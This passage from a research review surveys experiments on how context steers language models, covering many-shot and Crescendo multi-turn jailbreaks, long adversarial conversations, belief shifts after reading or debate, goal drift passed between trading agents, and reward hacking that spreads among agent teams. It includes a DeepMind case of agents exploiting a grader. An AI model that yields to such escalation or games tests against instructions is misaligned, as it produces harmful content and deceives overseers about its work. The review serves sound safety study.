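Every trial also ended with an explicit request for something harmful, so the harmful goal came from the user and not from the essays or the mock Latin. The study therefore shows that added text, and in some models length alone, can weaken a model's refusal when other parts of the prompt already push it to comply. It does not show that benign text alone can redirect a model toward something nobody asked for.

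Safety training may partly explain why harmless examples did so well. Before instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones. After tuning, the reverse was true. The developers of Llama 3.1 had trained it to resist many-shot attacks, which may have made it more likely to refuse after long runs of harmful answers without making it refuse reliably after other kinds of text.

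*When Refusals Fail* (2025) supports the more cautious reading of the effect of length. It tested AI agents on harmful and benign tasks after adding between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding. Padding of the same length made some models refuse more often and others less often. Models that accept a million tokens or more lost over half their performance on both kinds of task by 100,000 tokens. A long context can therefore make a model less safe, more cautious or less competent, and a tester has to measure which.

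### Which examples look innocuous

Examples can steer a model without an instruction and still be easy to spot. Anil and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used dialogues that contain no instruction to the model but consist of hundreds of answers to harmful questions, which a content filter can look for. The insults are just as easy to spot. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the harmless questions, essays and mock Latin would pass such a filter, but the instruction above them would not.

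In the harmless tasks that Anil and colleagues tested, ordinary examples change a model's answers in a regular way, but the user wants that change. The more worrying case would combine innocent-looking examples, no malicious instruction and an unwanted change in behavior.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to it in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, which studies *emergent misalignment*, the spread of bad behavior from one narrow subject to unrelated ones. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant recommending reckless investments or dangerous sports, then asked it 64 other questions, many about its values or wishes. About 30% of its answers were misaligned. The effect was almost as large when they left out every question that touched on money, physical risk, medicine or crime.

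Liu and colleagues also used examples in which the assistant stated common false beliefs, which are wrong but not harmful. These raised the rate of misaligned answers by 16.4 percentage points compared with the same statements presented as documents. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 12.5 points. A filter for dangerous content could catch reckless advice but would probably let these false beliefs through, although a fact-checker might catch them. They also screened GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several other models, and a number of those showed no gap, so this is a weakness of particular models.

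The experiment's main purpose was to compare examples with documents. When Liu and colleagues presented the eight reckless answers, with their wording unchanged, as excerpts to consult, Gemini gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The examples also had no effect when a label described them as mistakes to avoid, so the question-and-answer format was not responsible for the misalignment. They had an effect when the prompt presented them as the assistant's own behavior and left a space for its next answer. A filter that scores only the wording of the eight answers would give them the same score whether they appeared as excerpts or as the assistant's own behavior.

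## Experiments with reading, research and debate

Eight reckless answers had almost no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro when Liu and colleagues presented them as documents. But longer material can have a large effect. Many models answer political and moral questions differently after reading a book or debating another model. The main evidence comes from Geng and colleagues, who tested six models from 2025.

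### Ask, add context, ask again

In each trial, the researchers asked a model a question, gave it an activity that filled its context, and then asked the same question again.

Two of the activities were open attempts to change the model's mind. In debate, two models from different families argued opposite sides and could use any argument they liked. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to win over another with a single technique: facts, shared values, social norms, empathy or the endorsement of respected people. The other two activities involved no persuader. In reading, the model summarized a text it was given. In research, it received only a title, searched the web and wrote a report.

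The debate and persuasion experiments used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries that one model had answered and another had refused. In one dilemma, street artists want to put on a loud performance before the city has processed their permit. The reading and research experiments used 51 political questions, such as whether to support stricter gun control. Half of the 14 texts were conservative and half progressive, with authors ranging from Edmund Burke to Karl Marx, and the researchers cut them off at 80,000 words.

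Geng and colleagues measured *stated belief* by having the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. They measured *behavior* by what the model did or said it would do in a concrete situation. For many political questions, the model had to choose a tool, such as one to approve or deny an applicant at a simulated border post. GPT-5-mini then judged which political position the choice implied.

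The behavior measure is rough. In the published border example, the applicant lacks the required documents, and GPT-5-mini counts a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who opposes stricter controls might also deny the application, because the existing rules require documents.

### What changed

Each cell below shows the share of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the share of actions that changed. The persuasion column covers persuasion with facts.

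| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |
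| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |

GPT-5 changed most under direct argument. Facts worked best, but the other four techniques also changed 61–66% of its stated beliefs. Its agreement ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved by an average of 29 points after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 changed much less, partly because it often refused the safety queries and tended to convince its partner that the queries were harmful. A changed answer in these debates could therefore mean that a model had become more cautious.

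Reading had smaller effects, which varied greatly between texts. Grok 4 changed 13.7% of its stated beliefs after reading Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* and 51% after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*. Conservative texts generally had more effect than progressive ones, probably because the models started out mostly progressive and had more room to shift toward conservative views.

Research changed stated beliefs by about 10% or less, but it changed up to a quarter of actions. Geng and colleagues suggest that research changed beliefs less than reading did because the research agents kept only short excerpts and summaries of what they found.

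Several figures in the table don't match the paper's results for individual texts. The largest gaps in the reading column are for GPT-5's stated beliefs (13.5% in the table, but an average of 10.4% across the texts) and Grok 4's actions (23.3% in the table, but an average of 32.5% across the texts).

AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the paper's first author, mistakenly describes Grok 4 as having been trained on the 80,000 words. The words were only in the model's context, so the shift would disappear in a new conversation.

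Geng and colleagues stopped the persuasion after different numbers of rounds, from two to ten, to see how the shift develops. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed early and then leveled off, but their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Measuring only stated beliefs would therefore miss the later part of the effect.

They also varied the length of four texts from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. The shift generally grew with length for the two conservative texts, but usually appeared early or not at all for the two progressive ones. These results combine many questions, so they don't show whether the model's view on any one question moved gradually or flipped.

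### How much of the change is chance

Geng and colleagues don't report how often the models changed their answers when asked twice with nothing in between. Nam and colleagues, by contrast, asked each question 50 times before adding any context. The missing baseline matters most for the debates, because Geng and colleagues chose questions on which the models disagreed. On many of these, a model was probably close to undecided and might have changed its answer anyway.

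AIhub cites statistical tests as evidence that the shifts are not noise, but the paper's tests for reading compare the share of changed answers with zero. Random changes would also push that share above zero, so these tests can't rule out noise.

The direction of the changes is better evidence, since reading moved stated beliefs toward the politics of the text. However, random changes can also look like a conservative shift. GPT-5 initially gave the conservative answer to about 11 of the 51 questions, so if it changed a tenth of its answers at random, about four would go from progressive to conservative and only one from conservative to progressive. Random changes would not produce the progressive shift that followed progressive texts.

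The results for individual texts also give a rough upper limit on how many answers change by chance. GPT-5 changed none of its 51 answers after five of the 14 research tasks, so chance is a poor explanation for the 16 answers it changed after reading *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy program. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 5.9% of its answers after a book by Jürgen Habermas and 43.2% after Scruton's. These differences are strong evidence that reading affects the models' stated beliefs.

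The evidence on actions is weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23% and 33% of its actions after every text, regardless of the text's politics, and between 18% and 32% after every research task. These similar rates suggest that Gemini's choices varied from run to run and that the texts had little effect on them. This variation may also explain some of the apparent mismatch between beliefs and actions.

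*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) deals with this problem. Twelve models answered questions such as whether a piece of code was ready for release. They answered each question ten times in a fresh conversation and ten times after a series of earlier judgments that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

In a pilot with fresh conversations, 95.9% of answers matched the majority answer for the same item. At that rate, at most about 8% of answers would change if the question were asked again. This much noise would explain little of the 54.7% change in GPT-5's stated beliefs after debate, but it could explain most of the changes after research.

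The earlier judgments changed the rate of "no" answers by about five percentage points, and five judgments had as much effect as fifty. A single before-and-after comparison would easily miss an effect that small. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model's answers had already varied, which is another reason to expect large shifts on the debate questions. Temkit describes the shift as a move toward the earlier verdicts, but by the paper's definition of its score, the negative average means a move away from them, so the direction of the effect is less clear than its size.

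### When changing an answer is right

Geng and colleagues generated their moral dilemmas with an instruction to avoid any obviously correct answer, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. A model that changes its position in response to a good argument may be reasoning well, and it would be a poor debate partner if it never did. The 54.7% measures how easily GPT-5's position moves but doesn't show how often it moves for a bad reason.

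The shifts after reading are harder to defend. Models probably encountered *Capital* and Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* during training, or at least many discussions of them, so reading such a book again gives them little new evidence about gun control or rent control.

The shifts were also predictable, which is a sign of inconsistency under probability theory. A consistent reader's confidence in a claim before opening a book should equal the average confidence the reader expects to have afterward. Someone who is 60% confident that rent control works, and is sure that the next book will lower this to 40%, should already be at 40%. A model can usually tell from a famous book's title which way the book will argue. If the model still moves in that direction every time, it is giving the book too much weight.

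Geng and colleagues also tested whether the relevant passages caused the shifts. For each of ten political questions, they masked the sentences closest in meaning to the question. With 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than its specific information.

However, the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 76.7% of Grok 4's answers. The rest of the book also caused a large shift without them, but the masking may have missed some relevant arguments. For example, a general case for limited government bears on gun control without mentioning guns.

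Alternatively, the model may have kept its original view. After summarizing a conservative book, it may treat the next question as part of the same task and answer in the spirit of the book, as the theory of context as evidence would predict. The experiment can't distinguish this from a change of opinion, and the result is equally misleading for a user who wants the model's own assessment.

### Prior knowledge and the wording of a claim

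How much a text should influence a model depends partly on what the model has already learned. The model should ignore a note that gives London as the capital of France, but it should probably accept a note about a colleague's office having moved to the third floor.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined a *persuasion score* for a context c and a question q:

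ψ = Σ p(a | c, q) · log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. The score is zero if the context leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they move further. If a memoir lowers a model's probability of "yes" from 70% to 45%, the score is 0.13. A drop from 95% to 70% is also 25 points, but it scores 0.32 because the model was more certain to begin with. Averaging the score over many contexts gives the question's *susceptibility*, which measures how easily context in general can move the answer.

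The score doesn't show whether the answer moved in the direction the text argued for. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a version that measures movement toward a chosen target.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and their colleagues tested older Pythia models on 122 kinds of fact. Contexts that mentioned the person or place in the question nearly always had more effect than contexts that didn't. In the one model they examined closely, answers about people and places that appeared often in the training data were harder to change. This fits the theory of context as evidence, and it may help explain why planted reviews of obscure businesses work, since a model has little prior knowledge of those businesses.

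The wording of a claim also affects whether models accept it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) made false versions of 3,462 facts and expressed each in 19 ways. They then asked 16 models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, whether the original facts and the false versions were true. Appeals to authority, formal language and the tone people use with small children were especially persuasive, while tentative claims, rhetorical questions and reports of what someone else believes were especially weak.

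Two of the other persuasive forms were "Remember that..." and "Suppose that...". Both are closer to instructions than to evidence, and a model that accepts "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be doing what it was asked. The result for appeals to authority is more worrying, because a dishonest writer can easily name a reputable source.

Larger models and instruction-trained models usually resisted the false claims better, although the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-8B accepted them more often than the base version did. Because every claim was false, a model that ignored its context completely would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the larger models are better at judging claims or just less influenced by context.

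Some effects of context are clearly faults, because no sensible rule for weighing evidence would make a model less accurate after it read something true. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), one false statement before a question lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 22.4%. True statements also lowered accuracy in every model tested, and so did the model's own earlier answer.

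The wording of a question can also steer the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared political questions that contained opposite assumptions or used different contested terms, much as people call the same tax a "death tax" or an "estate tax". All seven models in the main analysis moved toward the position built into the question. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by wording each question the same way every time.

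### Tests with a known right answer

To tell good updates from bad ones, researchers need tasks in which they can calculate what the model should believe. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built two such tasks in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* In one, the model has to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, and in the other it has to find the fault in an electrical circuit. After every turn, the model lists all the possibilities that still fit the evidence, and a program checks the list.

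Suppose the candidate rules are "the numbers rise" and "the sum is over 10". The model learns that (9, 4, 2) breaks the hidden rule. The sum is 15, so only "the numbers rise" remains. From here, the model can go wrong in three ways:

- **Failing to stay:** it learns that (1, 2, 3) follows the rule, which changes nothing, but it revises its list anyway.
- **Failing to update:** it learns that the result for (9, 4, 2) was recorded wrongly, but it doesn't restore "the sum is over 10".
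- **Failing to isolate:** someone remarks that the answer is certainly the sum rule, without giving evidence, and it changes its list.

Qwen3.5-9B failed to stay in 47% of the number problems, failed to update in 60% and failed to isolate in 84%. A problem counted as failed if the model went wrong in any of three attempts, so these rates overstate how often it failed on a single attempt. If the attempts were independent, 47% would correspond to about 19% per attempt. In a smaller pilot with irrelevant remarks, the error rate was 20% for GPT-5.2 and 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

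Confident assertions misled the models most, ahead of flattery and time pressure. The models also became more likely to abandon positions they should have kept, or fail to update when they should have, as the relevant evidence moved further back in the conversation.

Explaining the correct procedure in the system prompt helped little, and raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of failed updates on the number problems from 60% to 69%. Training worked much better. When Xu and colleagues rewarded two small models for lists that matched the evidence, failures fell by an average of 70.9%. The improvement carried over from number problems to circuits and irrelevant remarks, neither of which the training had included. Failures to update fell along with the others, so the models had not simply become less likely to change their answers.

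Models can also update too little on evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama-3.1-70B estimate an opponent's hand in poker. Its estimates stayed closer to what the cards alone implied than to what it should have concluded from the opponent's bets. The same model could therefore give too much weight to a confident remark and too little to real evidence.

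It is unclear whether making models larger will solve this. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger models' updates were more consistent with Bayes' rule. But Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, found that further training on code and mathematics made a model's beliefs more consistent as its context grew, but size alone did not.

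The puzzles also leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding what counts as evidence. They define this in advance, so the model can safely ignore a person who says "I am certain". Outside a puzzle, that person may be an electrician who has just looked at the circuit. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much of this kind of context may stop responding to legitimate corrections.

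## Experiments with long conversations and long tasks

In the experiments on reading and debate, the text that changed a model's answers came mostly from outside sources, such as a book, a search result or an opponent. In a long conversation or task, much of the context comes from the model itself. Each reply stays in the context and influences the next one, so a small concession can lead to a larger one. When several agents work together, one agent's output can influence another agent in the same way.

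### Small steps in a conversation

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) gave the first clear account of how individually mild messages can together lead a model to produce harmful content. Its attack, Crescendo, opens with a general question about a subject related to the forbidden one. Later messages ask for a little more each time and refer back to what the model has just written. The user never has to state the harmful request in full, and the model writes the most objectionable text in the conversation.

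The researchers think this works because models continue patterns and give extra weight to recent text, especially their own. The researchers compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a bigger one.

They tried ten forbidden tasks by hand on seven models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and succeeded in all but one of the 70 combinations. In two of the successes, a separate filter then caught the output. However, they allowed themselves up to four attempts per task. When a model refused, they usually edited the message and sent it again, which removed the refusal from the context. Removing refusals probably helped a lot, since Chen and colleagues found that one well-placed refusal can stop most many-shot attacks.

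Crescendo uses instructions, because every message asks for something. But no single message needs to look harmful, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to detect.

### A hundred turns of pressure

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how safety changes as a conversation continues, including after the first unsafe reply, whereas Crescendo was designed to make a model comply. They gave three open-weight models a harmful opening request, either for specialized medical advice or for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model then played a user who kept pursuing that request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labeled each reply safe or unsafe.

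The opening request is at depth 0 and every message after it adds one, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. These are the shares of replies that the classifier labeled safe:

| Model | Request | Depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
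| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. In the first row, the safe share fell by about nine percentage points per reply up to depth 11, and by about 0.4 points per reply after that. A test that stops after a few turns would therefore detect much of the problem but not its full extent. The averages don't show whether a typical conversation worsened gradually or changed abruptly. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations record when each conversation first becomes unsafe, which would help to answer this.

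The cause of the decline is less clear. After about depth 30 to 40, the classifier labeled roughly half or more of the simulated user's messages safe, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. If each reply depended only on the latest message, the replies should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the earlier conversation matters, but caution that accumulated context may not be the only cause. A message such as "And after that?" looks harmless on its own but can still serve a harmful goal. The classifier may also judge a reply more harshly if it sees the hostile conversation around it.

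The existing experiments can't separate the effects of repetition, length, the user's messages and the model's own replies. A cleaner test would be to start a new conversation with the messages from late in a long one, or replace the model's earlier concessions with refusals, and measure how much safer the replies become.

Using a simulated user let the researchers collect 2,500 long conversations for each model and request, all with the same opening and the same kind of user. But the simulated user is also a language model, and it can drift from its role in a long conversation. Its messages may have become safer simply because it stopped playing an attacker. Real people also get bored, start a new chat or leave once they have what they want. The results therefore show what persistent pressure can do to these models, but not how often real users receive unsafe replies. Despite the large number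 of conversations, the study covered only two requests, and the rates could be quite different for a third.

### When models talk to each other

Conversations between models show how their behavior changes without a person steering it. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models by having pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes borrowed from a psychology experiment. Larger models drifted more in how they described themselves, and giving the agents a persona did not reliably prevent the drift.

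Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied where conversations between language models end up. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent supporting a claim and the other opposing it. The two agents were copies of the same model in some debates and different models in others. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic. What remained mostly reflected how a model argued, regardless of the topic.

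When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages started close to those of other models, then moved toward a region typical of that model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors because conversations tend to settle there. This also happened when neither agent had a side to defend, and a few repeated runs ended in similar places. As an extreme case, Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's finding that two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols in more than 90% of their conversations.

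One of the paper's measures divides the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of its nearest neighbor by the spread of the model's own final messages. The numerator always includes the model's own spread, so the score can't fall below 1. This means that scores above 1 don't show that the regions are separate, as Ko and Geiping take them to. Two models whose final messages had the same center and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2. The plots and the repeated runs are better evidence for the attractors.

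In debates between different models, each model usually moved toward its partner's region. Suppose a model ends at 0 on some line when it debates itself, and its partner ends at 10. If the model ends at 3 when the two debate each other, its pull toward the partner is 0.3. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. Some pull is expected because models replying to each other use some of the same words, but the differences between models suggest that some are much easier to influence than others.

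Models also picked up each other's habits without being instructed to. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do this more. Partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they had to defend, while Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive. Because the system prompt had assigned the positions, a model that became more neutral may have been returning to its default view rather than being persuaded by the other model's arguments.

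### Reminders against persona drift

Leins and colleagues used reminders to slow persona drift in simulated students with ADHD, as described in the theory section. Each student told a friend about a day at school. Every four turns, four AI judges rated the student's recent behavior on a clinical questionnaire with scores from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. As in the adversarial conversations, it fell fastest at the start, dropping roughly eight points between the first two ratings and then about 2.4 points per rating.

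The researchers tried three kinds of reminder:

| Reminder | Average final score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 |
| Two general sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 10.6–10.9 |
| The full persona description | 12.9–13.2 |
| Sentences about the particular behaviors that had changed | 18.9 |

For the last kind, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote two to four sentences of correction. Measuring drift was more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it. Reminders triggered by a set change in the score worked no better overall than reminders on a fixed schedule.

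The effect of a reminder also wore off quickly. With the fixed schedule, scores stayed almost level over intervals that included a reminder and fell by about five points over intervals that didn't. The five-point figure is somewhat inflated because it includes the steep initial drop. Still, the pattern suggests that the reminders held back the drift temporarily without removing its cause.

The targeted sentences may have succeeded partly because the model that wrote them saw the judges' ratings on each of the 18 questionnaire items, and the same items determined the final score. A different measure of the persona, which that model had never seen, would show how much of the improvement extended beyond those items.

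### Goal drift under pressure

An agent can drift in what it does as well as in how it talks. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) also used their stock-trading simulation, described in the theory section, to test pressure from news articles and emails. These contain criticism of the fund's strategy but no instruction for the agent to change its goal.

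All four models from 2024 drifted in this setting. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no more drift than in a run without pressure, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. A more emphatic system prompt greatly reduced the drift. While designing the experiment, the researchers noticed that emails appealing to helpfulness or harm avoidance worked better than blunt demands for a change.

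When agents had to return to their original goal after pursuing another, they failed more often by keeping old investments than by buying the wrong new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs of this kind. It first did so when Arike and colleagues made it continue a record from GPT-4o mini, the model most prone to drift. GPT-4o mini, in turn, did better when it continued Claude's record. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but they suggested that one agent could pass its drift on to another.

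### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in newer models. They measured drift at each step t as

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T

where S is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. With $70 million in the right stocks, $30 million in the wrong ones and nothing left over, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (70 − 30)/100 = 0.3. If the agent has invested its whole budget, the score is just the share in the wrong stocks. An agent that corrects its portfolio can return to zero.

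The researchers first gave each agent a profit goal and 30 steps of pressure to care about emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted from the goal, but all the newer models barely drifted. The researchers then had the other models take over one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and continue it for ten more steps. The system prompt still stated the profit goal, but several models that had resisted the pressure now failed to pursue that goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over. Models that reason before acting did better, though only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

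In a harder version, GPT-4o mini first pursued the emissions goal for 32 steps, as the system prompt required, and then failed to switch to the profit goal. Of the models that took over from it, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten steps. The others mostly recognized the right goal and bought the right new stocks, but didn't sell the old ones. Asking these agents about their goal might therefore not have revealed the problem. In the earlier study by Arike and colleagues, by contrast, the goals that agents stated at the end of a run closely matched their drift scores.

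Failing to sell old stocks may not count as inheriting a goal, because the new agent took over a portfolio as well as a record, so its score began high before it had made any decision. Giving an agent the same portfolio without the record would show how much the text mattered. The wording of the system prompt also mattered, since GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only after the researchers added a sentence saying that the budget included existing investments. The evidence of inherited drift is clearest for Qwen and Gemini in the first experiment, because they made the portfolio worse after taking over.

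A model's record of its own actions can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but the reasoning version of Claude usually noticed the new goal.

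How often a model obeyed its system prompt was a poor predictor of how well it resisted this kind of drift, though seven model variants are too few to measure the relationship precisely. To test obedience, the researchers put a profit goal in the system prompt, followed it with a user message that asked for low emissions, and counted how often each model kept to the system prompt. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 did so in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, even though it readily inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually obeyed the user, yet they resisted drift better than Qwen in several of the other tests. The poor prediction makes sense if a record works as an example of what the agent does, because it contains no rival command for the model to reject.

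The number of runs limits these conclusions. Menon and colleagues ran each stock-trading experiment with ten random seeds, which vary the available stocks and the messages. Ten runs are enough to reveal a large difference, such as when one model nearly always recovers and another nearly always fails. They can't show that a model is reliable, because one that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. All ten runs in the first takeover experiment also continued the same GPT-4o mini record, which the researchers had chosen because it showed drift. The experiment therefore shows that drift can pass from one agent to another, but not how often it would after an ordinary handover.

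Inheritance was also much weaker in a second setting, where agents ranked emergency room patients. They had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. But they used only five seeds here, and a model that fails a quarter of the time would pass all five runs 24% of the time. Drift toward treating the sickest patients first is also hard to regard as a malfunction.

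### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents working in teams constantly read each other's output, so one agent's bad behavior can enter many contexts. Vaid (2026) studied this with about 20,000 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

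Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's last submission and marked it accepted or rejected. When the file showed an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

Other experiments with the same model show which parts of the context mattered:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
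|---|---|
| An empty file | 6% |
| An empty file and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no such statement | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, with the statement | 96% |

The statement is a true description of how the system works, and the cheat is an example of behavior. Neither is an instruction, but each was enough to make many agents break an explicit rule, and together they affected almost all of them.

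The first accepted cheat had most of the effect. With GPT-4.1, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% with no accepted cheats in the file to 86% with one and 94% with three. In log-odds, the first cheat added about 4 points and the next two added about 1 point between them. This fits the diminishing returns in the formula from the theory section. But a cheat also shows the agent a method that works, which may be why agents often copied cheats even when the file labeled them as rejected. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated.

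The results varied greatly between models. With one accepted cheat in the file, 58% of agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra cheated, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This resistance may not hold for other Claude models. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Most of the change in behavior disappeared once its cause was no longer in the context. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents also cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. By contrast, agents in the stock-trading experiments inherited a full record and often continued the drift it contained.

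Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the task. Every task in the study was a programming problem with a single faulty test.

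In most of these experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. A Google DeepMind experiment shows that cheating can also start without being planted. According to Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working together on 71 open problems, and had correctly solved 37, when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared knowledge library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Constantin (2026) writes in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

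A single run like this can't show how much the shared library influenced the agents that cheated. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this problem about another group of agents, which shared exploits on a message board. Those agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may only have encouraged them. In Vaid's experiments with planted cheats, the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat, so an existing inclination to cheat can't explain the difference.

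The agents that reported the cheating at DeepMind did not stop it, and Vaid's results suggest one reason. After reading a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, only 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet labeled the cheat as accepted, but 82% cheated if it had.

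## Measurements inside the model during a conversation

The experiments on examples, reading and long tasks mostly measured steering by counting what a model said or did. A tester who can read a model's activations might see a change before it affects the output, or detect manipulation whose wording looks innocent. Both uses assume that a measurement means the same thing late in a conversation as it does at the start, which is often false.

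### Directions and projections

For every token a model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3-8B the list has 4,096 entries, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. To find a direction for formal writing, a researcher subtracts the model's average activations during casual writing from its average activations during formal writing. The result is a vector that points from casual to formal. Bigelow and colleagues used a similar method for traits such as psychopathy.

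Projecting new activations onto this vector measures how far they lie along it. If the vector v has length 1, the projection of activations h is ⟨h, v⟩, the sum of the products of their matching entries. In two dimensions, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), the projection is 3 + 8 = 11. If h changes to (13, 4), the projection is still 7.8 + 3.2 = 11, because the change is perpendicular to v.

The other common method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. A linear probe finds the direction that best separates two labeled groups, such as true and false answers. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations.

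Either method can produce a direction that measures the wrong thing. If all the formal examples were contracts, the direction may measure legal vocabulary instead of formality. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) searched two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for a direction that marks a model giving in when a user disputes its answer. Some candidates looked convincing, but they failed a stricter validation that a control direction passed.

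### The Assistant Axis

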